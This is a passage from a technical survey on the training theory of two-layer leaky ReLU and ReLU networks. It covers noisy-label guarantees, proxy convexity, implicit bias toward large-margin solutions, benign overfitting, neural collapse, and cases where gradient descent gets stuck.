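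The result is also weaker than its rates suggest, because it guarantees a good iterate somewhere before step T but not that the last iterate is good. Once g is near ξ/α, the proof does not rule out ⟨W, V⟩ shrinking again. In practice one would use a validation set to pick the best iterate, as Frei and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Experiments with a straight and a curved boundary

They tested the theorem on a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centered at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with negative labels on the left and positive ones on the right. They removed all points with |x_1| ≤ 0.5 to create a hard margin, flipped the label of every remaining point with |x_1| below a threshold b, and flipped a random 10 percent of the other labels. The best linear rule is still sign(x_1), but a nonlinear rule does better by reversing the prediction in the strips near the center. At b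 = 2.04, the best linear rule has an error of 25 percent and the best rule of any kind has an error of about 8 percent.

The network had 1,000 neurons with α = 0.1 and random first-layer weights of variance 1/m. Frei and colleagues trained it on 20,000 samples with η = 0.01 and averaged the results over ten random starts. Its accuracy nearly matched that of the best linear rule up to OPT = 0.30 and was slightly higher beyond that. At OPT = 0.25, the rate OPT/γ_0 is 50 percent even before including the theorem's constants, so the network did far better than the theorem guarantees. Accuracy barely changed with tanh activations, step sizes ten times larger or smaller, starting variances of 1 or 1/m², 100,000 neurons, or 100 passes over the data.

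Part of the reason is the architecture. Without biases, the network satisfies f(cx) = c f(x) for every c > 0, so its predicted label cannot change along a ray from the origin. It therefore cannot match the best rule, whose prediction changes at b on the positive x_1 axis.

Frei and colleagues then added trainable biases, trained both layers, and used 100,000 samples. With a starting variance of 1/m (a typical weight of 0.03), the network learned a curved boundary and came close to the best possible accuracy. With a variance of 1/m⁴ (a typical weight of one millionth), the boundary was almost exactly straight. They did not test whether much longer training would make it curve.

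In this setting, a theorem that covers every start cannot guarantee an error below OPT, because it includes the start at zero. A network that starts at zero only ever has two different neurons, w_+ with positive a_j and w_− with negative a_j. If there are m_+ and m_− copies of them, f(x) has the same sign as σ(m_+ w_+ · x) − σ(m_− w_− · x). The leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so this is also the sign of (m_+ w_+ − m_− w_−) · x. The network is therefore a linear classifier at every step, whatever the data, and its error never falls below OPT. Proving that a network beats linear classifiers requires an assumption that excludes such starts.

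The theorem's network can do better than linear rules when it starts from other weights. In another experiment, the inputs were Gaussian points in the plane, and the negative labels filled a wedge with its tip at the origin. A network without biases can represent this shape. From random starting weights of variance 1/m, the network learned a visibly bent boundary and clearly outperformed the best linear rule for values of OPT between 0.08 and 0.40. The theorem also covers this run, but its bound does not reflect the better performance.

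### Proxy convexity

SGD here follows the gradient of the logistic loss, while the proof bounds a different function, g. Frei and Gu (2022), in *Proxy Convexity*, turned this pattern into a general condition. A loss L is (g, h)-proxy convex if

⟨∇L(w), w − v⟩ ≥ g(w) − h(v) for all w and v.

Convex functions satisfy this with g = h = L. A step of gradient descent changes ‖w − v‖² by −2η⟨∇L(w), w − v⟩ + η²‖∇L(w)‖², so w moves closer to v as long as g(w) exceeds h(v) by more than a small amount that depends on the step size. The squared distance cannot become negative, so if the gradient norm never exceeds K and η ≤ ε/K², then from any starting point w_0, some iterate among the first ‖w_0 − v‖²/(ηε) has g(w) ≤ h(v) + ε.

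The two estimates for noisy labels combine into an inequality of this type. For the population loss and any c > 0,

⟨∇L(W), W − cV⟩ ≥ cγ(αg(W) − ξ) − 0.28.

The 0.28 comes from the norm estimate and the rest from the inner product. Increasing c makes the 0.28 negligible and brings the guarantee for g down toward ξ/α, but it also moves the target cV farther away, so training takes longer.

Frei and Gu themselves treat the network with a related condition, a proxy version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which in its original form says that the gradient is large wherever the loss is far from its minimum. Since ‖V‖ = 1, the estimate for the inner product gives

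‖∇L(W)‖ ≥ γ(αg(W) − ξ).

Every stationary point, including any spurious local minima, therefore has g ≤ ξ/α and classification error at most 2ξ/α. Their convergence proof requires the gradient to change gradually, so it applies to smoothed versions of the leaky ReLU. The 2021 proof requires zσ′(z) = σ(z) instead, so it covers the exact leaky ReLU.

The condition is demanding because it must hold at all weights. It can fail for ReLU networks, because if every neuron is dead on all the data, the gradient is zero while g = ½. *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality* (2022) uses a condition that must hold only along the training path, and notes that Frei and Gu's guarantee also concerns only the best iterate.

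Proxy convexity also covers a single ReLU neuron trained with the square loss on noisy real-valued labels. Let v be the best weight vector of norm at most 1, with loss F*. On one example, Frei and Gu take

g(w) = 2(σ(w · x) − σ(v · x))² σ′(w · x) and h(v) = |σ(v · x) − y|.

The function h measures the noise, and its average is at most √(2F*). The function g measures how far the trained neuron is from the best one, but only on inputs where the trained neuron is active. A dead neuron has g = 0 however large its loss, so a small g does not by itself guarantee a small loss. Earlier work by Frei, Cao and Gu shows that, under assumptions on the input distribution, a small g does imply a small loss, of order √F*, along the path of gradient descent. No polynomial-time algorithm is likely to reach F* exactly, even for Gaussian inputs. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis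 and colleagues, 2023) later improved the bound from order √F* to a constant multiple of F*, using a different efficient algorithm and milder assumptions on the inputs.

### Can the square root be improved?

For linear classifiers, the error guarantee depends on the inputs and the loss. In 2020, Frei, Cao and Gu proved the √OPT rate for gradient descent on the logistic loss, but the known lower bound for Gaussian inputs was only of order OPT √log(1/OPT). *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) settled the rate for the general class of inputs by constructing a distribution in the plane on which the minimizer of the logistic loss has error at least √OPT/(60π). This bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003 percent, but it shows that the square root is the right rate as OPT goes to zero.

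This happens because the logistic loss is sensitive to points near the boundary, even correctly classified ones. A longer weight vector lowers the loss on correctly classified points but raises it on mislabeled ones, and the two effects balance at a length of order 1/√OPT. At that length, correctly classified points within about √OPT of the boundary still affect the weights noticeably. Ji and colleagues placed such points to the right of the boundary's upper half and to the left of its lower half, so that they all turn the weight vector the same way. This tilts it by an angle of order √OPT, and the classifier is wrong on a similar fraction of the data.

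If the density of the inputs changes gradually around a circle, the pulls nearly cancel. Ji and colleagues prove that the logistic minimizer then has error of order OPT, up to logarithms. Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition, so for them a linear classifier has a better guarantee than the network. At OPT = 0.01, with constants dropped, the error bound is about 5 percent for the linear classifier and 10 percent for the network. Without the condition, a second phase of training corrects the tilt by running SGD from the logistic solution on the loss max(0, −z), which is zero for every correctly classified point.

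A bounded loss also avoids the problem. Any convex loss that is not constant is unbounded, so wrong labels far from the boundary can add a lot to it. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) proves that SGD on a non-convex loss finds a linear rule with error of order OPT for a broad class of inputs. With a hard margin, OPT/γ_0 is the best possible rate for linear rules trained with convex losses, up to logarithmic factors.

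These lower bounds do not apply directly to the network theorem. At α = 1 the network is linear, and long training with small steps moves it toward the logistic minimizer, but the theorem concerns the best iterate during training, which may be better than the end point.

Better bounds for networks come with stronger assumptions. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that a network of any width can fit the wrong labels exactly and still have a test error close to the noise rate. The proof requires a smoothed leaky ReLU, very small random starting weights, a noise rate below some constant, and data in two clusters, in a dimension larger than the square of the number of examples. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) shows that ReLU networks can come arbitrarily close to the smallest error that any classifier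 achieves, if training stops early enough. The required width depends on how complicated the true relation between inputs and labels is, and may be exponentially large in the worst case. Ji and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a network of reasonable width can always reach an error of order OPT, and this seems to be still open.

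## The classifier that long training produces

The perceptron argument bounds the loss and the error of a leaky ReLU network, but many networks fit the same data, and the argument doesn't identify which one training reaches. With the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound as every y f(x) goes to infinity, but their direction can converge. The direction alone determines the sign of f(x), because multiplying all the trained weights by c > 0 multiplies f by c if only the first layer trains, and by c² if both layers do.

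Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent from any start converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin. Late in training, each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about e^(−y f(x)). If two examples have y f(x) equal to 5 and 10, the factor for the closer one is about 150 times as large. Doubling the length of the weights raises that ratio to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary matter, and these determine the largest-margin classifier.

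### The margin problem and its stationary points

For a network, collect all the trained weights in one vector θ. The normalized margin is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) after scaling θ to length 1. Unlike γ, it is a property of the weights, and two networks with the same decision boundary can have different normalized margins. Maximizing it amounts to the following problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

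A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies the constraints and has multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 with

θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i), and λ_i = 0 whenever y_i f(x_i) > 1,

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. In other words, the weights are a combination of the gradients of the examples with the smallest margin, the same examples that dominate late training.

Lyu and Li (2020) proved that the normalized margin increases late in training and that every limit point of the weights' direction is a KKT point. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction converges. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) combine these results in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*. If the average logistic loss of a homogeneous network falls below log(2)/n (about 0.0007 for 1,000 examples), gradient flow drives the loss to zero and the direction of the weights to a KKT point. Below this threshold,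 the individual losses sum to less than log 2, so each is less than log 2 and every example is classified correctly. The perceptron argument shows that a leaky ReLU network with a fixed second layer reaches a loss below the threshold from any starting weights on separable data.

A KKT point need not have the largest normalized margin, because f is not linear in the weights and the problem is not convex. Suppose the data are x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and the network has two leaky ReLU neurons with both layers trained. The best network has a_1 = w_1 = c and a_2 = w_2 = −c, which gives f(x) = c²(1 + α)x and a normalized margin of (1 + α)/4. Another KKT point has a_1 = w_1 = c and both weights of the second neuron equal to zero. The gradient for that neuron is zero, so it satisfies the KKT equation. This network's normalized margin is α/2. At α = 0.1 the two margins are 0.275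 and 0.05, although both networks classify every point on the line identically. If both neurons start with positive weights in both layers, gradient flow keeps them positive and the normalized margin converges to the smaller value.

### When the loss starts small

The KKT theorem concerns gradient flow. For gradient descent, *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-layer Networks?* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2021) proved that a small enough starting loss guarantees convergence to zero loss, at any width and for any data set of unit-norm inputs. The activation is a smoothed ReLU that is zero below 0, quadratic on a short interval, and then a straight line. The second-layer weights are fixed at +1 and −1.

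The proof shows that, once the loss L is small, scaling up the weights θ lowers it further, so the gradient has norm at least (5/6) L log(1/L)/‖θ‖. A gradient this large keeps the loss falling at a rate of 1/t, provided that the step size grows with log²(1/L).

The theorem requires a starting loss of at most n^−(1+C), for a constant C that the paper leaves unspecified. The last inequality in the paper's lower bound on the gradient needs a C of about 20, which for 1,000 examples means a starting loss below 10^−62. Even if the inequality only has to hold at n = 1,000, the starting loss must be about 10^−22. The theorem is therefore about late training, and something else has to bring the loss down first. The paper gives one case in which a single step from small random weights brings it down far enough. In this case, the data form four tight clusters, two per class, and clusters from opposite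 classes are nearly orthogonal or point away from each other. The width needs to grow only like a power of log(nd). Some of these data sets are not linearly separable.

### Symmetric data and the largest margin

Lyu and colleagues found a setting in which gradient flow does reach the largest normalized margin. The network uses the exact leaky ReLU, and gradient flow trains both layers. The data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every example x, the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. If a linear rule through the origin generated the labels, adding these mirrored examples makes the data symmetric.

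On such data, every network with the largest normalized margin computes a linear function. Any network f can be made linear by replacing each neuron (a, w) with the two neurons (a, w)/√2 and (−a, −w)/√2, which leaves the length of θ unchanged. The new network outputs ½(f(x) − f(−x)), which is linear because σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + α)z. Its margin on a training example x is the average of the original network's margins on x and on its mirror image, so the smallest margin cannot fall.

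Lyu and colleagues draw Gaussian starting weights and multiply them all by a common scale. For a network with m ≥ 2 hidden neurons, with probability 1 − 2^−(m−1) over the draw, training from every sufficiently small scale leads to the linear classifier with the largest margin. This probability is 50 percent for two neurons and 99.8 percent for ten. They do not give a formula for how small the scale must be.

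The small start matters because it gives the neurons time to turn before the network's output affects the errors. While f is close to zero, each neuron follows

dw_j/dt = ¼(1 + α) a_j μ, da_j/dt = ¼(1 + α) w_j · μ,

where μ is the average of y_i x_i. The sum of a_j and the component of w_j along μ grows exponentially, while the rest of the neuron stays small. Each neuron therefore turns toward μ or −μ, depending on the sign of this sum at the start. From then on the network behaves like one with two neurons, which rotate toward the best linear separator and its opposite. The exceptional event is that all m sums have the same sign, which has probability 2 × 2^−m. The two examples on a line are a symmetric data set, and in this event gradient flow ends at the KKT point with margin α/2.

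Adding three examples can break this result. Lyu and colleagues take any separable data set whose largest-margin separator is the unit vector u and add the positive examples Hu, εu + Kv and εu − Kv, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to u, H and K are large, and ε is small. If the initial weights are small and satisfy |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, gradient flow then converges with probability 1 − 2^−m to ½σ(u · x), a network in which only the neurons with positive a_j contribute. Its boundary is linear, but some nonlinear network has a larger normalized margin.

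A rough calculation shows why. Early in training, the distant point Hu dominates. Neurons with positive a_j turn toward u and respond to this point with slope 1, while neurons with negative a_j turn away and respond with slope α. The negative neurons therefore grow α times as fast. With α = 0.5, they reach only about 0.001 by the time the positive neurons have grown from 10^−6 to 1. The negative neurons do not catch up later, because the other two points make the examples nearest the boundary positive.

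### Nearly orthogonal data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, drop the symmetry and assume instead that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. With R_max and R_min the largest and smallest input norms, the condition is

R_min² ≥ (3/α³) (R_max/R_min)² n × max over i ≠ j of |x_i · x_j|.

For 100 unit-norm inputs and α = 0.5, the cosine between any two inputs must be at most about 0.0004 in absolute value. Random Gaussian inputs satisfy this only if the dimension is at least about a hundred million. For n such inputs, the dimension must grow like n² log n.

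Training changes only the first layer, and the second-layer weights a_j are ±1/√m, with at least one of each sign. Under the condition, the margin problem has a single KKT point, which is therefore the global optimum. At this optimum, all neurons with positive a_j share one weight vector and all neurons with negative a_j share another, so the weight matrix has rank at most two. Every training example has exactly the same margin.

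This follows from the KKT equation for one neuron, w_j = a_j Σ_i λ_i y_i σ′(w_j · x_i) x_i. In the dot product of w_j with an input x_k, the term from x_k outweighs all the others combined, so w_j · x_k has the sign of a_j y_k. All positive neurons are therefore active on the same examples, so the equation gives them the same weights, and likewise for the negative neurons. A leaky ReLU network with only two different neurons has a linear boundary, as the analysis of zero starts for noisy labels showed.

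This boundary does not always have the largest margin possible for a linear boundary. Frei and colleagues show that if the network has equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, its margin is at least (1 + α)/2 of that maximum, or 55 percent when α = 0.1.

For gradient flow, the theorem holds from any starting weights, since the loss always falls below log(2)/n. But the limit can take a very long time to appear. Each neuron's gradient is a combination of the inputs, so any part of its starting weights that is perpendicular to all the inputs never changes. That part becomes negligible only because the rest grows, about as fast as log t. If the normalized margin is 1 and the unchanging part of the weight matrix has norm 1, its share of the total norm falls to a tenth after about 22,000 units of time. If it has norm 10, this takes about 10^43 units.

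Their finite-time theorem therefore needs a small random start, and it also assumes a smoothed leaky ReLU. It bounds the stable rank, a version of the rank that is barely affected by tiny singular values, defined as ‖W‖² divided by the square of the largest singular value of W. One step of gradient descent reduces the stable rank from order min(m, d) to a constant, and it stays bounded afterward. Frei and colleagues also trained a network of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, whose images are far from orthogonal. With TensorFlow's default start, the stable rank never fell below 74. With a smaller start, it dropped quickly to 3.25 and exceeded 10 only when the network began to overfit.

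Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) extended the gradient descent result to the exact activations, for equal numbers of positive and negative neurons. With the leaky ReLU, the stable rank of the weight matrix for each sign tends to 1. With the ReLU, they prove only that it stays below a constant. A ReLU neuron that starts inactive on an example gets no gradient from it, and updates from the other, nearly orthogonal examples hardly help activate the neuron on it. Neurons of the same sign can therefore end up fitting different subsets of the data. If each neuron fits a random half of its class and all examples contribute equally, the stable rank for that sign is about 2.

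In a leaky ReLU network, the positive and negative neurons point in partly opposite directions. If the inputs are orthogonal and of equal length and the classes are balanced, the full weight matrix has stable rank 2(1 + α²)/(1 + α)², or 1.67 at α = 0.1.

### Gradient descent with the exact leaky ReLU

Hashimoto (2025), in *Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent itself converges in direction for the exact leaky ReLU at any fixed width. The result is for the network of Frei and colleagues, with the exponential loss e^(−y f(x)) and inputs from two clusters, x = yμ + z, where μ is the signal and z is random noise.

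The proof assumes that the starting weights are small compared with the step size, so the first step sets each w_j to roughly a_j times a positive combination of the vectors y_i x_i. It also assumes that these vectors have non-negative inner products with each other. Each neuron with positive a_j is then active on all positive examples and inactive on all negative ones, and the reverse holds for the other neurons. Later steps preserve this pattern, so the outputs on the training data are linear in the weights. Gradient descent on the network is therefore gradient descent on a linear classifier in a larger space, and the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies. The loss falls like 1/t, and the limiting network has two distinct neurons and a linear boundary.

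The condition on inner products places no upper limit on the signal, so it allows data that are far from orthogonal. Hashimoto also treats nearly orthogonal data, where some inner products may be slightly negative. The starting weights can be nonrandom, but they must be very small. For 100 neurons, noise with variance 1 in each of 10,000 dimensions, α = 0.1 and the largest allowed step size, one version of the theorem requires every ‖w_j‖ to be below about one millionth.

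With Gaussian noise of this kind, the test error of the limiting classifier is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a constant times

√(n‖μ‖⁴ / (n‖μ‖² + d)).

Hashimoto proves an upper and a lower bound of this form with different constants. If n‖μ‖² is much larger than d, the expression is about ‖μ‖, which matches the best possible classifier up to the constant. If n‖μ‖² is much smaller than d, the expression is about ‖μ‖²√(n/d), and the network may fit the data perfectly yet generalize poorly. For example, if n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and the constant is 1, the error is about 0.004 percent when ‖μ‖ = 20 and 40 percent when ‖μ‖ = 5. In the second case, the best classifier would err on about three inputs in ten million.

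### Fitting wrong labels without harm

Benign overfitting occurs when a network fits its training data perfectly, including noisy labels, and still has a low test error. Hashimoto also uses the term, but the labels in that work are all correct and only the inputs contain noise. Hashimoto conjectures that flipped labels would not change the result when the signal is weak but would change it substantially when the signal is strong.

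*Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) covers training data with flipped labels. The inputs are x = √s y v + √(1 − s) ζ, where y is the true label, v is a fixed unit vector, s is the strength of the signal and ζ is Gaussian noise perpendicular to v with norm close to 1. An adversary chooses which k of the n training labels to flip without seeing the true labels.

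A linear rule can fit the flipped labels with little loss of accuracy on new inputs. The weight vector v/√s gives output +1 or −1 on every input, according to its true label. Adding about twice a flipped example's noise vector, with the appropriate sign, reverses the output on that example. In high dimension, a new input is nearly orthogonal to these noise vectors, so its output changes by a random amount with standard deviation of about 2√(k/d), compared with a signal of 1. With k = 10 and d = 1,000 the standard deviation is 0.2, so the rule misclassifies a new input only if the change is at least five standard deviations in the wrong direction.

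Karhadkar and colleagues show that the network does not do much worse than such a rule. They use the hinge loss and adapt the perceptron proof of Brutzkus and colleagues. From starting weights with norms of at most order √α/m, gradient descent reaches zero loss in finitely many steps, and the norm of the final weights is at most C/α times the smallest norm that fits the data, for a constant C. Keeping the norm small limits how much the noise can affect predictions on new inputs. If d is at least a constant times n and s is at least a constant times 1/k, the overfitting is benign. If s is below a constant times 1/d, the test error is at least 1/8, even though the network fits every training label.

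Earlier proofs for shallow networks assumed nearly orthogonal inputs, which required an input dimension of order n² log n. For n = 100, this is about 46,000, ignoring constants, while Karhadkar and colleagues require only a constant multiple of 100.

With carefully designed starting weights, benign overfitting can occur without high dimension. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) combines Gaussian starting weights with ReLU neurons that are active only on small caps of the sphere. Under gradient flow with inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, the network learns a smooth fit plus narrow spikes that absorb the remaining error at each training point. As the caps shrink, the spikes affect fewer new inputs. The proof compares training with a kernel method, so the features that make this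 work are present from the start. Xu, Wang and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can fit noisy labels on XOR clusters, where no linear rule fits the target, and still generalize almost optimally, though Karhadkar and colleagues note that the result needs a dimension of order n⁵.

### Neural collapse in ReLU networks

ReLU networks reach a similarly simple limit on more restricted data. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) assumes that the data are orthogonally separable, meaning that inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes have negative ones. Neural collapse is the observation that, late in training, the last hidden layer of many networks maps all examples of a class to nearly the same vector.

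Both layers train by gradient flow from a small start with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. For two classes, each sign of a_j must have a neuron that is active on some example of its own class, and no neuron may point exactly at the mean of the opposite class. While the weights are small, each neuron either dies or turns toward the mean of its own class. From then on, the neurons that respond to one class are inactive on the other, so the network splits into two linear networks that train separately. All surviving neurons of a class converge to one direction, the unit vector u_k that gives the class its largest possible margin γ_k. With weights scaled to length 1, the limit is

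f(x) = s_+² σ(u_+ · x) − s_−² σ(u_− · x),

where s_+² and s_−² add up to ½ and are proportional to 1/γ_+ and 1/γ_−. If γ_+ = 1 and γ_− = 0.5, they are 1/6 and 1/3, so the closest example of each class has the same output margin of 1/6. The features of a class lie on a single line, but may have different lengths, which is weaker than a collapse to a point.

With more than two classes, the theorem requires the starting weights to be partly aligned already. For ten classes, each neuron's second-layer vector must start within about 19 degrees of the ideal direction for some class. The theorem also requires inputs in the same class to have pairwise cosines of at least 0.73, even when all inputs have equal length, because ten vectors cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/9.

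### Which starts, and whether the neurons learn features

Among the theorems that describe the limiting classifier, only the gradient flow result for nearly orthogonal data holds from every start.

| Result | Activation and data | Start | What training reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Li; Ji and Telgarsky (gradient flow) | homogeneous network, any data | any from which the loss falls below log(2)/n | a KKT direction |
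| Chatterji and colleagues (gradient descent) | smoothed ReLU, any unit-norm data | tiny starting loss | zero loss |
| Lyu and colleagues (gradient flow) | leaky ReLU, separable and symmetric | small and random | largest normalized margin, linear boundary |
| Frei and colleagues (gradient flow) | leaky ReLU, nearly orthogonal | every start | two distinct neurons, linear boundary |
| Hashimoto (gradient descent) | leaky ReLU, two clusters | small relative to the step size | two distinct neurons, linear boundary |
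| Karhadkar and colleagues (gradient descent, hinge loss) | leaky ReLU, separable | small | zero loss with short weights |
| Min and colleagues (gradient flow) | ReLU, orthogonally separable | small, balanced, a suitable neuron for each class | one direction per class |

These networks pass the direct test of feature learning. When training starts from small weights, neurons with random directions turn toward one or two directions determined by the labeled data, and in Hashimoto's setting they do so within a single step. Lazy training cannot describe this, because the weights end up far from their starting values. When gradient flow starts from large weights, the same change happens in theory but may take too long to reach in practice.

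No theorem here shows that the networks pass the more demanding test of outperforming methods that use fixed features. With the leaky ReLU, the limiting network has a linear boundary, so a linear rule on the raw inputs makes the same predictions. In the symmetric case, plain logistic regression finds this same rule. For nearly orthogonal data, the network's margin may be smaller than that of logistic regression. The ReLU network of Min and colleagues can have a nonlinear boundary, but their theorem assumes orthogonally separable data, which a linear rule can also separate, and it does not compare test errors. For two Gaussian clusters of the kind that Hashimoto studies, the best possible classifier is linear, so feature learning could not beat a well-chosen linear rule.

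## Data and starting weights on which ReLU networks get stuck

The neural collapse theorem for ReLU networks assumes that each class has some neuron that responds to it at the start. Without such an assumption, a ReLU network can stop learning while its loss is still large, either because its neurons die, because they move too little, or because they all turn the same way. The simplest case has three data points and three trainable parameters.

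### Three points and two neurons

The three-point problem of Nguyen and colleagues has the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. The full network, with an output offset g, is

f(x) = σ(wx + b) + σ(−wx + b) + g,

where w, b and g are trained and the loss is the sum (not the average) of the three logistic losses. The pair (w, b) lies in one of three regions, apart from a boundary line:

- In the active cone, |w| > |b|, each outer point activates exactly one neuron. The output is |w| + b + g at the outer points and 2σ(b) + g in the middle.
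- In the dead region, b ≤ −|w|, neither neuron is active on any point and the output is g everywhere.
- In the linear region, b > |w|, both neurons are active on all three points. The terms wx and −wx cancel, so the output is 2b + g everywhere.

If w and b start as independent Gaussians with the same variance, the starting point lies in the cone with probability ½ and in each of the other regions with probability ¼, whatever the variance.

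Outside the cone the network gives all three points the same output z, so it must get at least one label wrong. Its loss is 2 log(1 + e^(−z)) + log(1 + e^z), which is smallest at z = log 2, where the network assigns probability 2/3 to the label +1. The loss there is log(27/4), about 1.91, which is only slightly below the 2.08 of a network that outputs zero.

From a dead start, gradient descent changes only g, and the loss stays at 1.91 or above forever. In the linear region w doesn't move either, because the two neurons' contributions to its gradient cancel. But b and g do change, and b may fall far enough to enter the cone. From w = 1, b = 2, g = 0, gradient descent with step size ½ enters it in two steps. From w = 0.1, b = 1, g = 0, gradient flow settles at b ≈ 0.48 and g ≈ −0.26, where 2b + g = log 2 and the gradient is zero. It is then stuck at a loss of 1.91, even though both neurons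 are active on every point.

### Large steps inside the cone

Let B be the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label at each outer point, and let A be the same probability at the middle point. Inside the cone, one step of gradient descent increases |w| by 2ηB. It also adds 2ηB to b, and subtracts 2ηA if b is positive. Since |w| never shrinks, an iterate can leave the cone only if a step takes b below −|w|, which puts it in the dead region. So for any sequence of step sizes, a run that starts in the cone either stays there forever or ends in the dead region.

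For example, a step of size 2 from w = 2, b = 1, g = 0 moves |w| to 2.19 and b to −2.33, which kills both neurons. A constant step size η ≤ |w|/2, at most 1 in this example, is always safe. Any η ≤ 1 is also safe if 2g < |w| + b at the start. Both conditions allow some steps larger than the textbook limit of 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with a constant step size η, the loss tends to zero in every run that stays in the cone and approaches 5/(ηt) after t steps. The weights (|w|, b, g) converge in direction to (2, 0, −1), and the decision boundary converges to |x| = ½, halfway between the classes. If the step size grows as κ|w| with κ at most ¼, the loss falls like 5/(2κ t log t).

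Much larger steps can work too. From w = 0.2, b = 0.1, g = −0.1 with η = 64, the loss rises from 1.94 to 23.9 after one step, then falls to 0.0005 after the second. The first step makes |w| very large and moves g too far, and the second corrects g. The theorem covers a range of starts in the cone and every sufficiently large step size, and the loss after the second step is exponentially small in η.

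The guarantees depend on the exact setup. A weight penalty can push a run out of the cone at a step size that would keep it inside without the penalty. If the two neurons have separate input weights w_1 and w_2, even gradient flow can leave the corresponding cone, and the convergence theorem covers only starting weights close to the limiting direction. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with 16 hidden neurons on the handwritten digits 3 and 5. Of 30 runs, 23 fit the data and seven ended with every neuron inactive.

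Random noise can revive inactive neurons when the data are linearly separable. *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data* changes the SGD update for the hinge loss so that a neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the label counts as active if w_j · x plus Gaussian noise is at least zero. The noise affects only this decision, not the network's output. For inputs of norm at most 1, second-layer weights ±1/√m and first-layer weights that start at zero, the algorithm makes at most m²(1 + 2/η)/γ² updates. This is the same bound as for a leaky ReLU with slope 1/m. It doesn't apply to the three-point problem, which has no margin γ.

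### Biases that start at zero

Neurons need not die for training to fail. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, study networks with one-dimensional inputs,

f(x) = c + Σ_j a_j σ(w_j x + b_j),

trained on the square loss. All biases start at zero, the default in the software libraries TensorFlow and Keras. The w_j start with typical size 1 and the a_j with typical size 1/√m, as in the widely used initialization of He and colleagues.

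The graph of neuron j bends at x = −b_j/w_j, so at the start all the bends are at zero and f is a straight line on each side of it. To fit anything more complicated, training must move some bends to where the data are. Holzmüller and Steinwart give the following data set:

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The best-fitting line on each side is y = 0, which has a loss of 1. A network with six neurons can fit all six points exactly. But with high probability over the random starting weights, no bend ever gets past −1 or 1, so the loss never falls below 1. Wider networks are more likely to get stuck, because the probability of escape shrinks roughly like 1/√m as the width m grows.

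This happens because the slopes of the two lines change much faster than the biases. The slope on the right is the sum of a_j w_j over the neurons with w_j > 0. Each a_j changes at a speed proportional to w_j, and with m neurons contributing, errors in the slope disappear in a time of order 1/m. Meanwhile b_j changes at a speed proportional to a_j, which is about 1/√m, so it moves only about m^(−3/2) before the errors are gone. A bend moves farthest if its w_j is tiny, but the smallest of m random weights is typically about 1/m, so even that neuron's bend moves only about 1/√m.

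This calculation needs the best line on each side to pass through the origin, or nearly so. Otherwise gradient descent must also correct the intercepts, which takes time of order 1, and the bends may reach the data in that time. The condition is restrictive, but adding three suitable points to any one-dimensional data set without an input at zero is enough to satisfy it. When Holzmüller and Steinwart shifted all six labels up by a small amount Δ in experiments, escapes remained about as rare as before until the width was well above 1/Δ.

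More data do not help in the following case. Suppose that the inputs keep some distance from zero, the best-fitting lines on each side of zero pass through the origin, and the true relation is not a line on each side. Let the width m grow with the number of examples n, but no faster than n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0, and let the step size shrink faster than 1/m. Then gradient descent is inconsistent, meaning that its test error does not converge to the best possible value as n goes to infinity, no matter when training stops. The networks are wide enough to represent the right function in the limit, but gradient descent does not find it. The same happens in higher dimensions if all the inputs lie on a line through the origin.

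The theorem also covers the leaky ReLU with any slope α other than ±1. The guarantee for leaky ReLU networks from any starting weights is for linearly separable classes and does not extend to fitting a curve. Gradient descent here is a form of lazy training with unusually poor features, because the network can adjust only a slope and an intercept on each side of zero. Random starting biases would spread the bends over the line, and a wide enough network could then fit the training data without moving the bends.

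Holzmüller and Steinwart also tried two-dimensional inputs, placed on three concentric rings of 11 points each. The middle ring had the label −2 and the other two had the label 1. Bends reached the data more often than in one dimension, but the probability of this again fell as the width grew from 128 to 8,192.

### Early alignment step by step

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, found a failure in which the neurons move, but all to the same place. They train both layers by gradient flow. Each starting weight is a random number of order 1 multiplied by λ/√m, where λ is the scale. Every neuron starts with |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖, so a_j never changes sign.

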